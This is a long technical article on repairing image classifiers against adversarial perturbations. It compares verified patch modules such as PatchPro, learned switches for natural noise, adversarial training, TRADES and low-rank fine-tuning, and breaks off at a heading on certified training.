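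In the DeepPoly example, the upper bound of neuron s was x₁ + 2. Its slope is 1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂, so the score selects x₁. After the cut, the bound is 2.67 on the half where x₁ is positive and 1.33 on the other half. The overall bound therefore drops from 3 to 2.67, a third of the way to the true maximum of 2.

The formula printed in Chi and colleagues' paper uses the signed slope. A coordinate with a slope of −5 would therefore rank below one with a slope of 0.1, although it affects the bound far more. Using the absolute value of the slope would avoid this.

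Splitting has limited use for images. A region in the 25th round has been cut at most 24 times, so in an MNIST image at least 760 of the 784 pixels still have their full range. Halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 regions. Splitting is better suited to networks with only a few inputs, such as the one in the car example, where a few dozen cuts can make every side of a region much shorter.

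### What the training costs

For a network with L layers of up to n neurons each, Singh and colleagues report that bounding one neuron takes O(n²L) operations. There are up to nL neurons, so bounding the whole network takes O(n³L²) operations, and doubling its width multiplies this by about eight. The neurons within a layer do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can bound them in parallel.

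PatchPro computes a bound for every region at every gradient step. The list of regions can double in each of the first ten rounds and then grow by up to 800 per round, reaching at most 12,224 in round 25. With ten steps per round, a patch that never finishes could require about a million region bounds. Most patches must finish far sooner. On the small MNIST network with a radius of 0.05, Chi and colleagues repaired 50 balls in 14.3 seconds, an average of less than 0.3 seconds per ball.

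Freezing N also allows a saving. The lead of class k over y in the repaired network is its lead in N plus its lead in the patch:

F_k − F_y = (N_k − N_y) + (P_k − P_y)

DeepPoly's linear bound on the first part stays the same during training because N's weights do not change. A program can compute it once for each region and then recompute only the patch's part, which takes much less computation when the patch is small.

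A small patch also keeps the bounds tight. Chi and colleagues tested patches made of one linear layer against patches with three additional hidden layers of 200 neurons on ResNet-18, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack failed in every ball repaired with the small patches and in 98% to 100% of those repaired with the large ones. They suggest that each hidden layer adds approximation error because its ReLUs, which a linear patch doesn't have, must also be enclosed between lines.

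### A constant patch passes the same proof

The simplest possible patch ignores the picture and always adds the same number to the right class's score. It can help show how much a verifier's proof that the ball is safe tells us about a patch. Chi and colleagues do not discuss this patch, so the following argument is an inference from their definitions.

Run DeepPoly once on N alone, over the ball, and let U be the largest of its bounds U_k. Now take the patch

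P_y(x) = c and P_k(x) = 0 for every k ≠ y

The bonus raises the right class's score by c everywhere in the ball, so it lowers every bound by c. If c is larger than U, all the bounds are negative and the ball is proved safe without any training. In the two-score example, U is 0.1, so a bonus of 0.11 is enough.

The bound doesn't have to be tight. A bound of 500 is useless in ordinary verification if the true value is −0.1, but here the developer sets c to 501. Interval arithmetic would work as well as DeepPoly, because the scores of a ReLU network over a ball are always finite and any finite bound is enough.

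The argument assumes that the patch runs only in this ball and that the developer knows the right label. Both assumptions hold inside PatchPro's repaired balls when the balls do not overlap, because the indicator detects exactly which inputs lie in each ball and the repair task supplies a labelled centre.

The set that gradient descent searches also includes constant patches, such as a linear layer with zero weights and a bias of c for the right class. With a learning rate of 10, the first step moves the patch a long way towards this one. For every wrong class with a positive bound, the step lowers that class's bias by 10 and raises the right class's bias by at least 10, so the bias changes alone lower the bound by at least 20. If no pixel value is negative, the weight changes lower it further. In the two-score example, one step at this learning rate would take the bound from 0.1 to −25.9.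 This calculation applies to linear patches trained by plain gradient descent. In a patch with hidden layers, the other weights change at the same time and could partly undo the effect.

Training a patch can also do worse than using a constant bonus. In the 2024 version of the experiments, with 50 balls of radius 0.3 on the small MNIST network, the trained patches corrected 47 of the 50 known adversarial inputs (94%), while a constant bonus would have repaired all 50. The other three inputs were still misclassified, so at least three balls had no valid proof.

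Once a ball is proved safe, no attack within its radius can change the answer. A look-up table of balls and labels would give the same guarantee without a patch or a verifier, so a proof is no evidence that the patch has learned to tell cats from dogs or that it would help with any other picture. A high share of proved balls is also weak evidence for the training method, since constant outputs would achieve 100%.

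A trained patch may disturb the scores less than a bonus of 501, although PatchPro's loss does not reward small corrections. The bonus would make the network look almost certain about every input in the ball, which matters if another program uses the scores as a measure of confidence. The repair condition and the five measures depend only on which class has the highest score, so a developer who wants moderate scores would have to add that requirement to the loss.

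The shortcut depends on the indicator, which ART lacks. A constant added to one of ART's scores would apply to every input. In the car example, adding a large enough constant to the "report" score would satisfy the rule, but the car would then report every object, including those moving away. ART's training therefore has to find weights that satisfy the rule where it applies and still give accurate answers elsewhere.

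### When a patch needs training

A patch's output must vary with the image if no single constant is correct for every input the patch handles. Whether a constant is enough depends on how the developer uses the patch.

A patch shared among several balls needs training only if the balls have different labels. If they all have the same label, a verifier can prove them all safe with one bonus larger than the largest of their bounds. With different labels, a bonus large enough to repair a cat's ball may make the network classify a dog as a cat, so the shared patch has to distinguish the two. This seems to be hard for the small patches that PatchPro uses. When Chi and colleagues tried a single shared patch on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack still found adversarial inputs in 92% to 99% of the balls.

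Where balls with the same label overlap, constant patches are safer than trained ones. Both constants add a bonus for the same class, so the second only increases the lead the first secured. Trained patches have separate proofs, which do not cover the patches' sum.

Where balls with different labels overlap, the developer could relax the contradictory repair conditions, for example by giving each point in the overlap the label of the nearer centre. If both patches still ran there, constant patches would fail, because their sum would favour the same class throughout the overlap, or neither class. The outputs of trained patches could vary from point to point, so the network's answer could change at the boundary between the labels. Constant patches would also be enough if a second indicator selected one patch on each side of that boundary.

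Training also matters when a constant correction cannot satisfy the rule. A constant is enough if the rule requires one fixed answer or forbids one. But in the two-neuron example for REASSURE, outputs from 0 to 3 had to fit between 0 and 2, and adding a constant shifts the range without narrowing it. The correction has to fall as x₁ rises, as REASSURE's linear correction did. A patch trained against a verifier could learn such a correction, and the proof would then show that the patch responds correctly to its input.

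## Patches on internal features of large networks

On a small MNIST network, a verifier can start from the pixels and bound the class scores over a whole ball of inputs. In a deep image classifier, the bounds soon become too loose to be useful. DeepPoly, the verifier in PatchPro's training, adds error at every ReLU that it has to enclose between two lines. The next layer then starts from ranges that are too wide, so more of its ReLUs have computed input ranges that include zero. DeepPoly has to enclose those too, and the error grows again. If the error at each layer widened the ranges by a factor of 1.5, they would be nearly 1,500 times too wide after 18 layers.

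The other obstacle is the time and memory that DeepPoly needs. Its running time grows with the cube of a layer's width, and the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 outputs 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers. A full table of coefficients between two layers of that size has 4.3 billion entries and takes about 17 gigabytes, while the graphics card that Chi and colleagues used has 24 gigabytes.

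PatchPro therefore starts the verification near the end of the network. The second-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-18 outputs only 512 numbers, called features, and the last layer computes each of the ten class scores as a weighted sum of them. The patch takes these features as input and adds its output to the scores.

### From a ball to a box of features

The verifier now needs to know which features the inputs in a ball can produce. PatchPro estimates this by sampling:

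1. Run the PGD and FGSM attacks inside B(x_i, r) and keep the altered pictures.
2. Run each picture through N up to the chosen layer and record its features.
3. Find the lowest and highest recorded value of each feature. These ranges form the smallest box that contains all the samples.
4. Train the patch P_i with DeepPoly on this box, using only the last part of N.

When the patch is a single linear layer, there is no ReLU between the features and the scores. DeepPoly's bounds on the box are then exact, so any gap in the guarantee comes from the box itself.

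Chi and colleagues also change the loss. For a pixel-level patch, the loss counts a wrong class only while its worst-case lead U_k over the right class y is positive. For features, they add up all the bounds, including the negative ones:

L = sum over k ≠ y of U_k

They also remove the test that stops training when the loss reaches zero, so that the loss falls as far as possible. A low loss then no longer proves even that the box is safe. For example, bounds of −5, −3 and 1 add up to −7, but the network could still choose the third class. A developer therefore has to check each bound separately.

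This loss has no minimum for a linear patch, which has a large effect at PatchPro's high learning rate. With ten classes, each step lowers the bias of every wrong class by 10 and raises that of the right class by 90. After 250 steps of plain gradient descent, the right class has gained a lead of 25,000 from the biases alone. The weights push the same way, because features that come out of a ReLU are never negative. A patch trained like this would behave much like a constant bonus for one class, whatever picture it received. (This is a calculation from the published algorithm, not a measurement of the trained patches.)

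### Why a verified box does not prove the ball

The box contains the features of the sampled pictures, but the ball contains far more pictures. Consider a network with two inputs, a ball with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5, and two features:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The right class always scores 1.5 and the wrong class scores h₁. At the centre h₁ is 1, so the network is correct. An attacker raises h₁ by increasing both inputs, and FGSM and PGD both end at (1, 1), where h₁ is 2 and the wrong class wins. Neither attack has any reason to explore h₂, which does not affect the scores. If the program records the centre and the end points of the attacks, the box is

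1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ = 0

Suppose the patch adds 1 − 2h₂ to the right class's score. This raises the score by 1 everywhere in the box, so it exceeds the wrong class's score by at least 0.5 and the verifier accepts the patch. But the ball also contains the input (1, 0), whose features are (1, 1). There the patch subtracts 1, which lowers the right class's score to 0.5, below the wrong class's score of 1. The original network classified this input correctly, so the patch has created an error inside a ball that it was supposed to repair.

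PatchPro's training is unlikely to produce this patch, since it raises the right class's weights instead of making them negative. The example shows only that the proof for the box doesn't extend to the ball. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the box unsound and claiming no guarantee for repairs in feature space. So for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), the evidence that the repaired balls are safe is that AutoAttack failed to break them.

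One way to recover the proof is to run a verifier through the early layers and compute a box guaranteed to contain every feature vector the ball can produce. Chi and colleagues rejected this because a precise box takes too long to compute. A constant bonus avoids the difficulty, because any finite bound on the whole network is enough to prove it safe. So the trained patch, rather than the size of the network, makes the guarantee hard to keep.

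### One linear layer against three hidden layers

Chi and colleagues also compared small, single-layer patches with large ones, which have three additional hidden layers, on VGG19, another convolutional network for CIFAR-10. With 512 features, a small patch has 5,130 parameters and a large one has about 185,000. A thousand small patches would add about half as many parameters as ResNet-18 has, and a thousand large ones would add more than 16 times as many as ResNet-18 has.

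The extra parameters didn't help. The two sizes differed most in the defense generalization success rate (DGSR), the share of test inputs around which a fresh attack fails:

| Network and radius | Small patches | Large patches, 50 balls | Large patches, 1,000 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 4/255 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| VGG19, 8/255 | 93.4% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-18, 4/255 | 88.3% | 60.0% | 87.2% |
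| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 88.3% | 68.6% | 86.6% |

For every number of balls, the small patches' scores equaled the original networks' accuracy on clean images, which follows from how the allocation rule assigns patches. Large patches did no better than small ones in any of the 20 settings.

Repair times were similar for small and large patches. On ResNet-18, repairing 50 balls took 266 seconds with small patches and 293 with large ones, and repairing 1,000 balls took about 5,300 and 5,900 seconds, or between five and six seconds per ball in each case. On VGG19 with 1,000 balls, the large patches were faster.

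The approximation error from hidden layers may explain why AutoAttack broke a few of the balls repaired with large patches, which DeepPoly also verified less often. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap on test inputs, which reached 28 percentage points, because the verifier's bounds don't cover those inputs, however tight they are. A linear patch trained this way favours its own class for any non-negative features, but a patch with hidden layers can favour a different class outside its box, so it may do harm when the allocation rule assigns it to a new picture.

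### One patch for all the balls

The single shared patch corrected only 8% to 18.2% of the known adversarial inputs, compared with 100% for separate patches. On the test inputs, the shared patch's DGSR was only 1.4% to 7.9%.

Adding a shared linear patch is equivalent to replacing the last layer. N's last layer computes Wh + b from the features h, and the patch adds Ah + c, so the repaired network computes (W + A)h + (b + c). The new layer must classify correctly from features that the attack has already altered enough to make the old one misclassify the input. Using one patch per ball avoids this problem because the indicator already determines which label to favour.

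The number of patches matters less than this information about the label. If the indicator still looked up each ball's label, ten constant patches would be enough for 1,000 balls in ten classes. The indicator may therefore account for most of the difference between 100% and 18%, with little due to what the individual patches learned about images.

The shared patch may have failed partly because of the loss used to train it. In all 20 settings, its repair success rate was identical to its repair generalization rate, the share of other adversarial inputs from the same balls that it corrected. The two rates would be expected to match if the network gave nearly the same answer to all those inputs, and the loss could cause this. If Chi and colleagues trained the shared patch with the loss that has no lower limit, each step raised the bias of any class with more than a tenth of the balls and lowered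 the bias of any class with less. With 18 cats among 100 balls, for example, the bias for cat would rise by 800 per step. The network cannot have given one answer everywhere, since AutoAttack broke most of the balls that the patch had seemed to repair. Still, a shared patch trained with a better loss might do much better, so the experiment doesn't show how much a patch can learn without the indicator's help.

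### Learned switches for natural noise

Three methods published in 2023, before PatchPro, also kept the original network and added parts to it. They dealt mainly with natural corruptions such as fog, blur and camera noise. A foggy photograph from a new camera is not close in pixel distance to any stored picture, so each method had to learn when to intervene instead of relying on that distance.

*DeepPatch*, a workshop paper from May 2023, describes the simplest method. It retrains a complete copy of the network on corrupted images, so the patch is at least as large as the original network. A second classifier, the arbiter, is trained to detect corrupted images and send them to the copy, while clean images go to the original. The method doesn't need the original training data, which a developer may no longer have. In tests with 15 kinds of corruption and four networks, it did better than three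 competing methods in most cases.

*DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method with the same name, which replaces individual filters. A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position in an image. To choose which filters to replace, the method sets each filter's output to zero in turn and measures accuracy on perturbed validation images. In each layer, it selects the filters whose removal raises accuracy most, or lowers it least. It then adds a new filter alongside each one and trains only the new filters, on clean and perturbed images.

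The switch is at the first patched layer, where both the old and the new filters run. It computes the share of positions at which exactly one of the two gives a positive output. If the old filters give a positive output at one of four positions and the new ones at all four, the share is 0.75. The program sets a threshold halfway between the average share for clean validation images and the average share for perturbed ones. Every patched layer uses its new filters when the share is above the threshold and its old ones when it is below, in which case the network gives exactly its original output.

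Wei and colleagues tested this on six networks and report that it preserved accuracy on clean images and made the networks substantially more robust, whereas competing methods either lost accuracy or gained little robustness. One of the networks, a ResNet32, started with 93.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 42.3% on blurred ones. The program made the perturbed images by random blurring, or by random shifts and similar spatial changes, without searching for the change most likely to fool the network, although the paper calls them adversarial. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who runs PGD, and who could also try to keep the switch below its threshold.

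*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a patch that can act at different depths. It divides the network into stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and attaches a small classifier called a probe to each stage. For a misclassified picture, it measures how strongly each probe's prediction depends on its stage's weights, using the average squared gradient (an estimate of Fisher information). It treats the stage with the highest value as faulty.

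A second small network, the gate, learns to predict these values from the activations, because the correct label is not available when the classifier is in use. If the predicted values add up to more than a threshold, a single patch shared by all the stages runs at the stage with the highest prediction. The patch takes that stage's input and adds a correction to the stage's output.

The "NAS" in the name stands for neural architecture search, which chooses the patch's layers automatically. Fang and colleagues first train a large patch, containing many candidate operations, on unlabelled images from where the classifier is used, with tasks such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. They then sample 200 smaller designs and keep the best. Finally, they train the chosen patch on labelled failures (100 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) and the ordinary training images that trigger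 the gate. Together, these make up 3% to 6% of the number of images that the competing methods used.

Fang and colleagues tested the repaired networks on other noisy pictures that the original network had misclassified, so the accuracy before repair was zero. Averaged over 15 kinds of noise, the repaired CIFAR-10 networks classified 34% to 37% of them correctly, compared with 31% to 32% for the best competitor, DeepRepair, which retrains the whole network. On Tiny ImageNet, PatchNAS reached 23% and the best competitor 21%. PatchNAS did worse than a competitor, 30% to 35%, when one of the CIFAR-10 networks had to handle all 15 kinds of noise at once. Most repairs took less than ten minutes once the probes and the large patch were ready, while some competing runs took more than 11 hours.

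The gate usually recognised failures well. For most kinds of noise, it scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen correct case more than 90% of the time. But it can only indicate that a picture is probably misclassified and where to intervene. The patch still has to work out the right class from the picture, and it failed to do so in roughly two thirds or more of the failures.

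## Adversarial training and adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training attacks a network during training and updates its weights on the inputs the attack finds. The same weights process every picture, so the finished network needs neither stored images nor an indicator. But it has to classify an altered picture from that picture alone, and a weight change made for one picture can affect the output for any other.

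### Training on the worst input found

The training objective contains one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, r) of L(F_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ denotes all the weights of the network F, and (x, y) is a training picture with its label. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes these probabilities by exponentiating each class score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The inner maximum is the worst loss in the ball, and the outer minimum is over the weights, so that this worst loss is low on average.

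Finding the exact maximum for a deep network would take far too long, so training uses the best input that an attack can find. Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard choice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical setting for CIFAR-10: ten steps of 2/255 each, from a random start, in a ball of radius 8/255. One training step then goes as follows:

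1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed, run the attack on each picture and keep the altered version.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights.

The next step attacks the updated network afresh, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a fixed list of bad inputs.

The two-score network that served as an example of patch training shows what changes when the weights themselves move. Class 1 is right at (0.6, 0.2), and the worst point within 0.1 is (0.5, 0.3), where class 2 leads by 0.1. Give each score a bias, initially zero, and take one gradient step of size 0.1 on the cross-entropy at the worst point. The lead of class 2, formerly −x₁ + 2x₂, becomes

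F₂ − F₁ = −1.052x₁ + 1.969x₂ − 0.105

At the worst point in the ball, class 2's lead over class 1 is now −0.04, so the whole ball is classified correctly. But the new formula also applies far outside the ball. At the input (0.2, 0.12), the lead drops from 0.04 to −0.08, so the output changes from class 2 to class 1. If class 2 was right, the training step has created an error. A patch with an indicator would have stayed off at that input. In adversarial training, only the other training pictures can prevent such errors, by pushing the weights back, so a developer needs a broad training set as well as the list of faults.

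### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 to control the balance between accuracy on clean pictures and robustness. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, write its loss for one picture as

L = CE(F(x), y) + β · KL(F(x′), F(x))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities for the altered picture x′ differ from those for the clean one, and is zero when they are the same. Only the CE term uses the label, so the KL term is small whenever the network gives nearly the same probabilities throughout the ball, even if its answer is wrong. A network that returned the same probabilities for every picture would have a KL of zero but would be useless. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training.

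Raising β is supposed to trade clean accuracy for robustness, but beyond some point it can lower both. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried five values on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small squares and compares them. As β rose from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. For WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, Wang and colleagues had found in 2023 that β = 5 gave the most robustness. A comparison with TRADES, such as Chi and colleagues' evaluation of PatchPro, therefore depends partly on how well the experimenters tuned β.

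### What the search costs

Bartoldson and colleagues measure training compute in forward passes, each of which runs a batch of pictures through the network once. Computing the gradient for the weights takes as much compute as about two more passes, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack step needs only the gradient for the picture, so it takes two. A search of k steps therefore adds 2k, and a step of adversarial training with plain cross-entropy takes 2k + 3. With ten attack steps, this is 23 passes, almost eight times as many as an ordinary training step.

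TRADES takes a little more computation. The search takes 20 passes plus one for the clean picture's output, the loss takes two, and the gradient takes four because it runs through both the clean and the altered picture. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

A one-step attack would reduce the computation to five passes, but the resulting network may have no robustness at all. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the one-step attack FGSM at a radius of 4/255 kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, its clean accuracy was 84.89%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero in all three runs. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand the one-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to other perturbations within the same radius. Adding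 random noise before the step raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 to 41.65%.

Newer fast methods are better, but not always reliable. The basic method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four ResNet-18 runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

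### Current results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench records published networks' clean accuracy and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the progress since 2017 has come with more training images. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 real photographs without human labels. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used 50 million images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million. The last row of the table comes from Wu and colleagues' own AAAI 2025 paper, and the other rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The perturbation radius is 8/255 in every row except TRADES, where it is very slightly smaller.

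| Training | Network | Extra pictures | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
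| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Even the best of these networks fails on a quarter of the test images under attack. The last two runs each processed about 500 million images, counting repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues report that their training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs on a Google TPU v4-256 system at 3.18 steps per second. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, that run took about 43 hours on a machine far larger than most developers have.

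MeanSparse is less robust than the 75.28% reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which names it the most robust CIFAR-10 model. MeanSparse takes the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to this operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without it.

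Recent gains at a fixed network size are small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a diffusion model's internal features as a training signal alongside its synthetic images. This raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and its robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

How much further could larger runs go? Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks and fitted a formula to their losses. For a network with p parameters, trained on s synthetic pictures indistinguishable in quality from real ones, it predicts a loss of

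6.69/p^0.24 + 9.89/s^0.23 + 0.48

Because the exponents are small, halving the middle term takes about 20 times as many pictures. The constant 0.48 stays the same however large the network and the data become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The researchers estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Such a long extrapolation is rough at best, but it suggests that closing the remaining gap will require better methods.

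The predicted limit may be partly due to the test itself. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that the best network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer recognisably showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. There were few judges, and none was independent of the study. The finding still matters for repair, because a ball contains the same pictures whichever network classifies them. If the judges were right, the balls around at least 7% of the test images contain pictures that should not keep the original label, and a repair proved for the whole ball would force the network to give them that label.

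### Why the protection reaches new pictures

A classifier with two classes and a single weighted sum shows how training on some pictures can protect others. Let the margin of the right class be M(x) = w·x + b. The lowest margin in the ball around x is

M(x) − r·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The attacker's gain, the amount after the minus sign, is the same for every picture. Training on the worst points favours weights that keep this gain small compared with the margins, which helps new pictures as much as training pictures. A patch that adds a constant bonus changes only b, so it doesn't change the attacker's gain.

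In a deep network, the attacker's gain differs from picture to picture, so the protection is not guaranteed to carry over to new pictures. The table shows how often it does, because the 10,000 test pictures were not used in training. Patches without an allocation rule do not give new pictures this protection.

The protection can also be largely limited to the training pictures, a problem called robust overfitting. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, tracked a small ResNet through adversarial training on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate dropped, accuracy on attacked training pictures kept climbing, while accuracy on attacked test pictures rose briefly and then declined. They cite earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues in which the two accuracies differed by more than 50 percentage points. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting also occurs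 with strong multi-step attacks, and the network does resist attacks on the pictures it was trained on.

Jeddi and colleagues argue that adversarial training overfits because it has to fit a whole ball of points around each picture instead of a single point, which requires a more intricate boundary between the classes. With too few pictures, the network can bend the boundary around each training ball without learning where it should run elsewhere. Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple two-class model that robust classification needs more samples than ordinary classification.

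Wu and colleagues' experiments show how much extra data can help. They trained a smaller vision transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images, then tested it with 40-step PGD. With only the real CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy was 77.16% on clean images and 56.85% under attack. With nine generated images for every real one, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so a convolutional network would probably gain less. Wang and colleagues take a precaution that needs less computation. They attack the network on 1,024 held-out images after each epoch and keep the version that does best.

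### The price in clean accuracy

Robustness and accuracy can conflict because some details that identify a class are easy to alter. Suppose two measurements distinguish cats from dogs. The first is 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs in 90% of pictures, and the reverse in the rest. The second is always 0.55 for cats and 0.45 for dogs. A network that relies on the second classifies every clean picture correctly, but an attacker with r = 0.1 can change every cat's value to a dog's. A network that relies on the first is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. No network can be right about every clean picture and still be right 90% of the time under attack, because an input of (0.8, 0.45) may be an unaltered but unusual dog or an ordinary cat that someone has altered.

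In this example the balls around a cat and a dog overlap, which should be rare for CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 8/255. The loss of clean accuracy seen in practice may therefore come more from limited data and imperfect training than from a real conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The leaderboard supports this, since the two have mostly risen together as training sets grew.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by 7.59 percentage points on average, with a range from 0.11 to 15.76. For the 41 networks with an exact match in design, the average gap was 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 with exact matches only.

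The networks in these comparisons share the same design, but many of the robust ones were trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary ones did not have. With equal data, adversarial training might well reduce accuracy by more.

### Fine-tuning a trained network

Adversarial training can start from the weights of an already accurate network instead of from random ones. Jeddi and colleagues gave ten epochs of PGD training to a WideResNet-28-10 that had already trained for 200 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate started low to preserve the network's accuracy on clean images, then rose for a few epochs and fell quickly, which left little time for robust overfitting.

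The fine-tuned network classified 88.15% of clean test pictures correctly and 51.7% under 20-step PGD. Full adversarial training of a slightly different network gave 87.25% and 45.84%. Fine-tuning took 486 minutes and full training took 5,418, about eleven times as long. The fine-tuning time excludes the original clean training, which a developer with a finished network has already done. Fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-100, where both methods used the same network design, scoring 68.15% against 62% on clean pictures and 23.29% against 20.5% under attack.

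Some of this advantage arises because the full training suffered from robust overfitting, which early stopping can reduce. In the same comparison, a faster method that trains from scratch and reuses adversarial images from earlier epochs reached 50.96% in 134 minutes, although on a different network. The comparison also used a weaker attack than AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, so the 51.7% figure is not comparable with those in the table above.

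Accuracy under attack also depends on the network's training before fine-tuning. When Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 pictures to the clean training only, accuracy under attack after the same ten epochs of fine-tuning rose to 52.8%. They also tested ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with a radius of 2/255. After fine-tuning, a standard ResNet-50 had 43% accuracy under attack, and one whose earlier training used about a billion pictures had 50.5%.

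An ordinary network of nearly the same design had a clean accuracy of 95.01%, so fine-tuning probably lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, which is still a large loss for a repair. Fine-tuning also used all 50,000 training images, which a developer with only a finished network and a list of 50 faults may not have.

### Fine-tuning small added modules

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

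W = W₀ + α·AB

where A is tall and narrow, B is short and wide, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 768 rows and columns, it holds 589,824 weights. With 16 columns in A and 16 rows in B, the adapter has 24,576, about 4% as many.

For an input h to the layer, the output becomes W₀h + α·ABh. This adds the output of a small trained network to that of a frozen layer, the same arrangement as a patch module at the end of a classifier. Unlike the patch module, an adapter has no indicator, so it adds its correction for every picture and leaves the layer's output unchanged only where ABh is zero. The adapter also has no information about which label to favour, so a constant bonus for one class would not work. It has to change how the network processes the picture so that the altered cat is still classified as a cat. However, it can help with pictures that no one has stored, and it has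 no indicator for an attacker to turn off.

The single shared patch that failed in Chi and colleagues' experiments faced much the same problem. But it could change only the last layer and trained on at most 1,000 balls, whereas adapters can sit in many layers and train on a full data set.

AutoLoRa fine-tunes the whole network, although it is named after a low-rank adapter. Xu and colleagues found that the two terms of the TRADES loss often pull the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which makes training unstable. They therefore add a low-rank branch to the network for clean images, and the clean loss updates only this branch and the final classifying layer. They train the main weights on adversarial images, using both the true labels and the branch's probabilities for the clean versions as targets. The developer discards the branch after training, since the robustness is in the main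 weights.

Several later methods do train the adapters alone. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) places them only in the last part of an encoder that handles pictures and other kinds of input. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains them on a few labelled examples for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and reports clearly better resistance to FGSM and PGD. That result is hard to interpret without a test against a stronger attack. *Elytra* (2025) trains an adapter, which it calls a "security patch", on adversarial pictures with their true classes and adds it to a vision transformer. A developer can remove the adapter and recover the earlier network exactly, as with PatchPro, but it affects every picture while it is in place.

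Adapters appear to give up some robustness compared with full fine-tuning. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compares both with SAFT, a method that updates less than 5% of the network's existing weights and adds none. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using the vision transformer Swin-B, SAFT was 3.35 percentage points better than LoRA and about one point worse than full adversarial fine-tuning, which puts LoRA about four points behind full fine-tuning. SAFT's clean accuracy was 2.5 points below that of full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the frozen weights, which leave less freedom to fit clean images. In some cases SAFT was more robust than full fine-tuning, perhaps because it overfitted less with fewer weights to change.

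### Certified training

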